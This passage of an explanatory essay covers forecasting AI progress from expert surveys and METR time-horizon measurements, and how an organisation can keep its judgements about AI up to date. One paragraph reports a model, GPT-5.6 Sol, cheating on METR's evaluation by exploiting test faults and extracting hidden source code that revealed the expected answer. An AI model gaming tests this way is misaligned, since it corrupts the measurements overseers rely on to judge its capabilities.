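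The panel then forecast time horizons for programming tasks at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This increase was already about 84% of the rise the experts had expected, with more than seven months to go. Eighteen days after the survey opened, its baseline was about half the longest measured horizon.

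*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's account of that survey, also reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its definition is demanding: a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

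Readers often quote such a date without its condition, that AGI arrives at all. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it ever does, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% later, probably in the late 2050s if she also shares the panel's median of a 75% chance by 2065, on the same condition.

Metaculus forecasts are much earlier. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The dates differ partly because Metaculus's definitions don't require most of an expert panel to agree, and partly because of who chooses to forecast there.

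These dates move when people change their minds, which doesn't show whether the earlier dates were wrong. Cotra's 2020 report put AGI around the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the original forecast about twenty years too late, but AGI in her sense hasn't arrived, so the article is only comparing her forecast with newer opinions. In 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts to later dates. If next year the Metaculus date moved from 2032 to 2030, we would know that its users had become more confident of rapid progress, but not whether they had been wrong before or were wrong now.

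In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd judged his own forecasts from March 2025 too slow as well. His rule of thumb is to assume that what a company leader expects in six months will take between six and 18 months. The rule fits the period he chose, but nobody has yet tested it on another.

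### Why no single correction works

Suppose someone had concluded from the 2022 tournament that forecasters underestimate AI, and so raised every median forecast in the AI Digest survey by a fifth. The OSWorld forecast would have been almost exactly right, at 72%, and the Cybench forecast would have improved from 62% to 74%. But the RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts would have become less accurate, the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have been an impossible 106%, and the revenue forecast would still have been $11 billion too low.

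Correcting forecasts according to which group made them would be no safer. Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts in 2022, but by 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks, at an 80% success rate, by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. People's long-range views also don't show whose forecasts for the next year will be right. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted AI test results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

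Nobody can tell from these records whether first impressions led to the underestimates, because none of them include when the participants first used AI or what they thought of it. A superforecaster who tried a clumsy chatbot in 2021 might still have had a low opinion of the technology when he made his forecasts in 2022. But even if participants with poor first impressions did give lower forecasts, those impressions might not be the cause, since people who tried AI early may also differ in what they read and what work they do.

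Other causes would produce the same errors. Some forecasters started from old figures, misread the question, ignored the trend or guessed wrongly about what companies would publish. Minerva and o3 raised scores so suddenly that even careful forecasters could have failed to predict the increases. People also tend to underestimate compounding growth, whatever their first impression of the technology.

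The most direct suggestion of anchoring in these records is a guess by a participant in the Hypermind forecasts, who commented that the platform displayed current scores and that this probably pulled less informed people's forecasts down. The FrontierMath forecasts are a counterexample, because the median moved too far after o3. On the expert panel, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and 74% of them changed their estimate by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. They may have updated too little, or they may have been right to think that nine months of news was weak evidence about 2040.

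A survey could separate these explanations by showing a random half of the participants the August revenue figure and then the December one, and showing the other half only the December figure. Both halves would know the current value and be equally likely to misread the question. If the first half still gave lower forecasts, the old figure would be the reason.

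## Forecasting from a series of measurements

The revenue forecasters in the AI Digest survey started from an old figure. Even with the current figure, a forecaster can be badly wrong if she misjudges how fast it will grow. People who estimate the result of repeated doubling without calculating it usually guess far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

### Why guesses about doubling come out too low

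In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published experiments in which people continued a growing series of numbers. One series began at about 3 and grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so it would reach about 22,000 in the tenth year. Nine out of ten participants guessed less than half that.

If a series follows *e*^(*bx*), each value is *e*^*b* times the one before, but people continued it as if the factor were α*e*^(β*b*). Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that α was 1 or a little above and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who has watched a quantity double at every step would expect the next step to add about 15% and the next three together to add about 50%. Three more doublings would actually add 700%.

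Giving people more of the series didn't help, but inverting it did. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found much smaller errors when the numbers decreased, though still only about a quarter of the people who worked from numbers met the researchers' standard. A time horizon that keeps doubling can be inverted in the same way. A manager who has to split a 40-hour project into pieces no longer than the horizon needs 40 pieces when the horizon is one hour, then 20, 10 and 5 as it doubles.

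The bias also affects people's financial estimates. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Stango and Zinman (2009) studied the bias in household finance, where it can lead people to underestimate both how much their savings will grow and how much they will owe on loans.

No experiment seems to have tested the bias on measurements of AI. The AI Digest survey comes closest. Its participants expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year when it grew nearly 4.8-fold, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8, much better than in the laboratory. But the two results aren't really comparable, because the survey's participants had to guess the growth rate, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's could see it in the numbers. The survey's participants could also use a calculator, which is the obvious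 remedy for the bias.

### Start with current, comparable figures

METR's time horizons are the best-known series for forecasts of this kind. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives each model the same tasks several times and fits a curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task, *t* is the time a person needs to complete it, and *s* is a slope that sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Both *t* and *h* are measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works alone for two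 hours.

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To update the baseline, a forecaster should look up the newest measurement on the day she makes the forecast and check which models haven't been measured. In early September 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measured time horizon. The highest point on the chart therefore represented the best model METR had measured, and an unmeasured model may have been better.

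Her points should also come from the same version of the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and measured 14 models again. Although the models hadn't changed, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also shortened from 165 days to 131, so anyone who combined old figures with new ones would have measured a mixture of AI progress and changes to the test.

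### Choose a scale and more than one window

Suppose that at the end of January 2026 the head of a software company wants to forecast the horizon of a leading model that will be released on 5 February. METR's new table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released 273 days later, in November.

Dividing 320 by 60 gives 5.33, which is about 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time is 273/2.4, or about 113 days. February 5 is 73 days after the release of Opus 4.5. If the horizon grows exponentially, it should reach 320 × 2^(73/113) minutes, or about 8.3 hours, by then. If it grows in a straight line, it gains 0.95 minutes a day and should reach about 6.5 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, and METR's corrected figure for it is about 12 hours.

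The exponential forecast was closer, but one result can't establish which curve is right. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The choice of curve makes little difference over a few weeks but an enormous difference over several years, as the table shows. The last column uses METR's working month of 167 hours.

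| Method, starting from 320 minutes | Doubling time | 5 February 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the two points | None | 6.5 hours | 11 hours | 2053 |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 131 days | 7.9 hours | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Exponential through the two points | 113 days | 8.3 hours | 50 hours | June 2027 |
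| METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 93 hours | February 2027 |

A long window averages out lucky and unlucky measurements, but it is slow to reflect a real change of pace. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models of 2025 reached the seven-month trend's predicted horizons one to three months early. A short window would have shown that acceleration sooner, but it includes fewer models, so a single odd result can distort the trend. If the windows give similar answers for the date that matters, the forecaster needn't choose between them. The exponential trends' forecasts for 24 November 2026 differ by a factor of almost five, and the forecaster should report that difference.

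The scale of the chart also matters. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value, steady doubling appears as a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. That suggests plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale before drawing a trend through them. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that either scale can mislead people in the wrong context. On a logarithmic chart, the distance from 10 hours to 20 looks the same as the distance from one minute to two, so a forecaster should convert her answer back into hours before basing any decision on it.

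### Give a range, then score it

Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and neither of these is precise. METR's 95% confidence intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the true horizon was at the top of the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at the bottom for Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 400 days. In the opposite case, it was about 60 days. Both extremes are unlikely, because errors in the two measurements tend to be in the same direction. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), discussing an earlier estimate for Opus 4.5, says the model's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5 hours.

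The simplest way to get a range is to multiply both ends of the Opus 4.5 interval by the expected growth. For 5 February this gives about 4 to 19 hours, with a central estimate of 8.3 hours. This range leaves out uncertainty about the doubling time, which hardly matters over 73 days but would be the main source of uncertainty over two years.

The measured 12 hours falls inside the range. It is 1.4 times the central forecast, which puts Opus 4.6 about two months ahead of the 113-day trend. The forecaster should score herself by this ratio, because a four-hour error matters far less in a forecast of 100 hours than in a forecast of one hour.

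METR also changed its method between the forecast and the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The January figures contain the same mistake, so it is fairer to compare them with 14.5 hours, which would put Opus 4.6 three months ahead.

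But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the 12-hour estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks that anyone can read online. By that figure, Opus 4.6 was about three weeks behind the trend. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of them happened to suit the model. So the model was either well ahead of the trend or slightly behind it, depending on whether those tasks are counted, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

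The trend moved much less. Metavert reports that, after the correction, METR's doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days (interval 104 to 158), compared with 131 days in January. Someone who had replaced the whole trend with the newest point would have overreacted.

Ignoring the data point would also have been a mistake. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had closed a good part of the gap to that figure by February.

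The head of the software company should therefore decide in advance what would change her forecast. She might drop the 196-day window if the next two leading models both beat it by more than three months. She might recalculate everything if METR changes its tasks, and stop using the series for the newest models once those models reach the end of METR's range.

### A first success is not reliability

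METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that at an 80% success rate the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.4 doublings.

If that ratio holds and the horizon doubles every four months, a model should complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time by around January 2027, about 14 months after Opus 4.5 first completed them half the time. With the 196-day doubling time, the wait would be about 22 months. The ratio held for the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's figures imply that its horizon was about 70 minutes at 80% and 12 hours at 50%, again a gap of about 3.4 doublings.

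Even 80% may be far too low. A company that gives an agent five jobs a week, each with an 80% chance of success, gets all five right in only one week out of three. METR notes that some tasks aren't worth automating below 98%, particularly those where a failure is serious or hard to spot. Rearranging METR's formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

*t* = *h* × ((1 – *p*)/*p*)^(1/*s*)

The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about 0.58. At 95% the formula gives about two minutes, and at 98% about 22 seconds. These figures illustrate how steeply the horizon falls, but they aren't measurements. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves could double its estimates of recent models' 80% horizons and cut its estimates of their 50% horizons by up to 35%,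 so the true gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may be narrower than 3.4 doublings.

A single success is still informative. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group. One success on a task would rule out its being a task GPT-5 always fails, so its chance of succeeding on the same task again would be about 83%. Its chance on a different task of the same length would still be about 50%.

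The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Where a trend stops working

A percentage score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially or even in a straight line. If the museum's system goes from passing on 12 of 30 loan agreements to 21 in six months, a straight line predicts 30 after another six months and an impossible 39 six months after that. It is better to extrapolate the odds (passes divided by failures), which rise from 12:18 to 21:9, a factor of 3.5. If they keep growing by that factor every six months, the score will reach about 27 and then 29. The highest achievable score may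 also be below 30 if some of the marking is wrong.

A time horizon has no obvious maximum, but its growth could still slow. Schonger and Sele note in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) that most real exponential processes eventually meet a limit, so an S-shaped logistic curve may fit the long run better. But the first part of an S-curve looks exponential. Suppose a horizon of 5 hours would double each period without a limit, but is growing towards a limit of 100 hours.

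| Periods from now | No limit | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 2 | 20 hours | 17 hours |
| 4 | 80 hours | 46 hours |
| 6 | 320 hours | 77 hours |

METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so even after four periods a forecaster might not be able to tell the two curves apart. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated limit. This is a good reason not to name a limit, but one may still exist.

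Limits on computing power are one possible cause of a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argued that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. A developer can raise that share from 5% to 50% only once, and after that its spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than its total computing budget.

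A trend can also break because the test changes. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a test covering chip design, law, finance and other fields, on which the best model scored 12%. A new test starts a new series, and one score is no evidence about the trend. A reader who remembers scores above 90% on older tests might still take the 12% to mean that AI has got worse or was never as good as it seemed.

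METR's own series no longer has enough long tasks to measure the most capable systems reliably. None would take a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to need at least eight hours had human timings, and METR estimated the rest. Since the tasks with the longest estimates are the most likely to be overestimates, horizons near the top of the range are probably too high. *Impact of modelling assumptions* suggests that correcting for this could lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain.

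Critics had complained about gaps in the task set before it saturated. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that separated the leading models in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argued that the series could show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods, because the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped even though Sonnet was clearly better. METR largely agrees, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

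Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. A forecaster shouldn't treat such a figure as an ordinary measurement in her series.

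### How METR, Epoch AI and a sceptic read 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities, those useful for AI research and development, are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. It says some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not every four as the article says. The four-month figure comes from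 more recent models, so a doubling time should be given with the dates it covers.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can still track progress when one test saturates. Epoch AI put the leading score at 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, and at 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It reported a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, public models improved in 2026 at about the same rate as before.

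The two series agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. But the rule comes from models that METR had measured, so some of the agreement is to be expected. The agreement also can't show that the rule still holds for models beyond the range METR can measure directly, though people now use it to estimate those models' horizons.

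Progress inside Anthropic may have been faster. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to the company's data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on abilities that are easy to measure. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

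Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The trend also depends on which models are included. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Epoch AI's steady trend and METR's acceleration could therefore both be right, because Epoch AI's trend covers the best public models from all companies, while METR's covers a single company's models, including three that nobody outside could use.

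Naam mainly objects that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI to calculate how long a task models can complete 80% of the time. The result is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

METR would expect part of that gap, because its tasks are self-contained and it times people who are new to them. Somebody who knows a project well might be up to ten times as fast. Even after allowing for that, a three- to fourfold gap remains, which could come from vague instructions, messy code and goals that no computer can check. Naam's figures are a better guide than METR's to the length of the jobs that a researcher at an AI company can hand over to AI today.

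OpenAI's internal figures are weaker evidence about the speed of progress. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But as models improve, researchers probably give them harder and less clearly described work, including jobs they wouldn't have tried with earlier models. The success rate on 16-minute jobs could then stay level even while the models got better. OpenAI could find out how much of the slowdown is real by saving a few hundred of its June tasks and giving them to each new model.

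## Keeping an organisation's decisions up to date

OpenAI will rerun its June tasks only if someone there is responsible for it. Any organisation that has decided what AI can and can't do for it has the same problem. Suppose a travel insurer tests a chatbot on handwritten hospital invoices, rejects it, and tells its 60 claims staff that AI can't read such invoices. A year later the staff may still believe this, although nobody remembers which model failed or how badly. The insurer may also still use an email-sorting system that it approved the same week and hasn't checked since.

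It can guard against both mistakes by keeping a register, a list that gives each judgement about AI an owner and an expiry date.

### What goes in the register

The entries in this example are invented.

| | Rejected use | Approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Can't read handwritten hospital invoices well enough for staff to pay from its figures | Safe for sorting emails into eight queues, if staff check each queue daily |
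| Evidence | Right total and currency on 31 of 50 invoices (pass mark 47) | Right queue for 388 of 400 emails, including all 25 medical emergencies |
| System | GPT-6.2 Sol, paid plan, chat window | Email supplier's AI feature, model unknown |
| Date tested | 7 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| Owner | Head of claims | Customer service manager |
| Expires | 7 March 2027 | 9 March 2027 |
| Review early if | OpenAI replaces the model, or a quick check gets nine out of ten invoices right | The supplier announces a change, staff move more than 5% of a week's emails, or anyone finds a missed emergency |

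Other people can question the judgement if they can see the evidence. The system sorted all 25 emergencies correctly, but by the Wilson formula it could still miss up to 13% of emergencies. If the insurer receives ten such emails a month, the system could miss more than one a month. The manager should therefore rely on the daily check and keep telling customers to phone in an emergency. If the insurer later drops the daily check, the approval no longer applies, even if the model hasn't changed.

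The owner needs the authority to pay for a new test and to switch the system off, but shouldn't be the only person marking the answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets conditions for outsiders who review the company's risk assessments. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. For example, a customer service manager who persuaded the board to buy the email feature can arrange its review, but a colleague with nothing to gain should do the marking.

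The insurer must also decide what happens when an entry expires without review. An expired rejection should become "unknown", which allows staff to propose a new trial but not to start paying claims from the chatbot's figures. If an approval for sorting emergencies expires, the work should go back to people. An approval for something harmless, such as drafting notices about the office picnic, could run for another month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a cautious default of this kind, under which the company would treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

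*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), part of Anthropic's website, works much like a register. It keeps the original wording of each past safety goal, with the date the company set it, the target date and the result. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and described how it would compare the two sets of findings. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. This is Anthropic's own verdict, but readers can compare it with what the company set out to do.

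A date by itself doesn't make anyone act. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The insurer's expiry dates have a more direct effect, because an approval lapses unless the owner renews it. Renewal should require a new test, because otherwise the owner could change the date every three months without checking anything.

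### Record the age of the model, not only of the study

If an entry relies on published research, it needs the publication date and the name of the model the researchers tested. Morabito and colleagues' experiment, for example, was published in July 2026 but tested no model released after 2025. That gap matters little for their main question, how a description affects people's opinions, but it would matter a lot to anyone using their scores to decide what current models can do.

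The delay can be longer in medicine, where researchers may need ethical approval and patients' consent before they start. Suppose a hospital team begins a trial in January with a chatbot released the previous October. The team submits its paper in August, and the paper is published the following February, when the model is 16 months old. A clinic that reads it six months later is judging a model nearly two years old.

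Some of this delay is avoidable, as when a team tests an old model because it is free, even though a better one is available. Peer review then adds a delay that the team can do little about. Anyone measuring how far medical research lags behind AI should therefore compare the tested model with the best one available both when the trial began and when the paper came out.

A study of a model that has since been replaced can still be useful to a clinic. The clinic's contract may keep it on the old version, or it may want to use the study's cases in its own test. The new model will probably do well if the old one did, but the clinic should still check. If the old model failed, the clinic has a reason to test the new one before ruling it out.

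### Calendar, release and capability triggers

AI developers have to decide how often to repeat their own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Their rules tie repeat tests to a schedule, the release of a new model, or a sign that a model has become more capable.

| Date of rule | Company | When it would look again |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | After three months |
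| October 2024 | Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | At each major deployment, with deeper tests from time to time |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | In a report every three to six months, with separate analyses of significantly more capable models |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release |

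Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Two early rules also used this measure. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It also planned to set warning thresholds below the danger level, so that a model would be less likely to cross that level unnoticed between evaluations.

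Calendar triggers are simple and work even when the supplier announces nothing, but a short interval can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter cycle had made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, so they could have understated what it could do.

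A company looks suspicious when it misses a deadline and then doubles the time allowed, though the explanation is plausible. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A judgement that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore needs a much larger margin to last six months than to last three.

Each of Anthropic's reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so six months after publication the information could be seven months old. The current rule reduces this problem by requiring the company to publish a risk analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases in the meantime. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

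Release triggers can waste money if every new version leads to a full test. OpenAI changed the main model behind paid chat four times between March and November 2026, and a $4,000 test each time would have cost the insurer $16,000. Release triggers can also miss changes, since a supplier may alter the harness or replace a model under the same product name.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines frequent tests that are easy to repeat with occasional deeper ones, because the company now releases models more often. The insurer could do the same by running ten saved invoices through the system on the first of each month and after every known update. It would repeat the full test of 50 when the system gets nine or fewer of the ten right, or when the entry expires. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research by an international group of experts, also combines full editions,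 published in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter Key Updates, published in October and November 2025.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's capability as a lower bound. That is sensible when the danger is that somebody else will get more out of the model than the testers did. Better instructions might also raise the insurer's score of 31 out of 50. But the insurer can only save what its own staff can achieve with the system, so it shouldn't approve the system on the assumption that someone cleverer could make it work.

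A capability trigger has to be specific. "Nine out of ten saved invoices" will cause fewer arguments than "when AI gets good at handwriting". But even the organisation that sets a trigger may find it hard to word. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, partly defined as a doubling of the rate of progress. In April 2026 it explained that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down equally, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

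An early sign can justify a precaution before anyone is sure. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. By 18 August, OpenAI was requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating only on 1 September, after more tests. If the company had waited for certainty, Astra could have gone more than three weeks without the extra monitoring. Likewise, if one customer reports that the insurer's email system missed an emergency, staff can read every incoming email for a few days while the manager investigates.

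Wider access should also trigger a review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to public release, because the same model can do more harm with more access. If the insurer also lets its email sorter send replies, the register needs a new entry. The old evidence covers only sorting, and staff can't take back a reply refusing a claim the way they can move a misplaced email.

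Approved uses can get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose an update lowers the share of correctly sorted emails from 97% to 94%, which doubles the number of errors. In a sample of 50, the manager would expect three errors instead of one or two, and would probably dismiss the difference. In a sample of 400, she would expect 24 instead of 12, which is much harder to attribute to chance. She can also count how often staff move an email. This takes almost no effort, but the count will be too low if staff have stopped looking for mistakes.

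### When a new test is worth its cost

The head of claims has to decide whether to test invoice reading again now or wait three months. A full test costs $4,000, and a usable system would save $10,000 a month. If the current system has a 20% chance of being good enough, testing now is worth 20% of three months' savings, or $6,000, which is more than the test costs. If the chance is only 10%, testing now is worth $3,000, so he should wait.

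This slightly understates the case for testing now. If the system passes, he won't need the test he would otherwise have run in three months. Allowing for that, he should test now if the chance of success is greater than:

*p* = *C* / (*S* × *m* + *C*)

*C* is the cost of the test, *S* is the monthly saving, and *m* is the number of months he would otherwise wait.

| Situation | Test now if the chance is above |
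|---|---|
| $4,000 test, $10,000 a month, three-month wait | 12% |
| The same, but rerunning a saved test costs only $1,000 | 3% |
| The same as the first, but with a one-month wait | 29% |
| The same as the first, but saving only $4,000 a month | 25% |

The second row is a good reason to build a repeatable test. Writing the answer key and choosing the invoices may account for most of the $4,000, and he doesn't have to pay for them again.

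He can only estimate the chance of success. A colleague who remembers the first failure vividly may say 10%, while one who has just read about a new model says 20%. These estimates fall on either side of 12%, so their disagreement affects the decision, and a quick check could help settle it. If they had said 20% and 40%, they could have stopped arguing and run the test.

Suppose the ten-invoice check costs $300. A usable system passes it 90% of the time, and an unusable one 20% of the time. If the system has a 10% chance of being usable before the check, a pass raises that chance to 33% and a failure lowers it to about 1%. So he should run the full test after a pass and wait after a failure. On average, this plan is worth about $1,700 more than waiting three months, while going straight to the full test would lose $600.

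These figures are correct only if the full test never passes an unusable system. If it passed 5% of unusable systems, and each such mistake cost $40,000 before anyone noticed, the expected loss at a 20% chance of success would be $1,600. Testing now would still be worthwhile, but the net gain would fall from $2,800 to $1,200. If a wrong answer could leave a customer stranded without treatment, he shouldn't decide on the basis of an average saving alone.

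The same reasoning applies to systems already in use. Suppose rechecking the email sorter costs $500. If there is a 5% chance that an update has damaged it, and an unnoticed fault would cost $16,000 before staff found it by other means, the recheck saves $800 on average. That is more than it costs, so the manager should do it even though it will probably find nothing wrong.

### Buying on a forecast and switching too often

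Someone who learns that his view of AI is a year out of date may overcorrect and plan around systems that don't exist yet. The head of claims might expect the next model to read invoices perfectly and lay off the staff who read them before the model is released. Even if he is right about the trend, the model may not arrive when he needs it.

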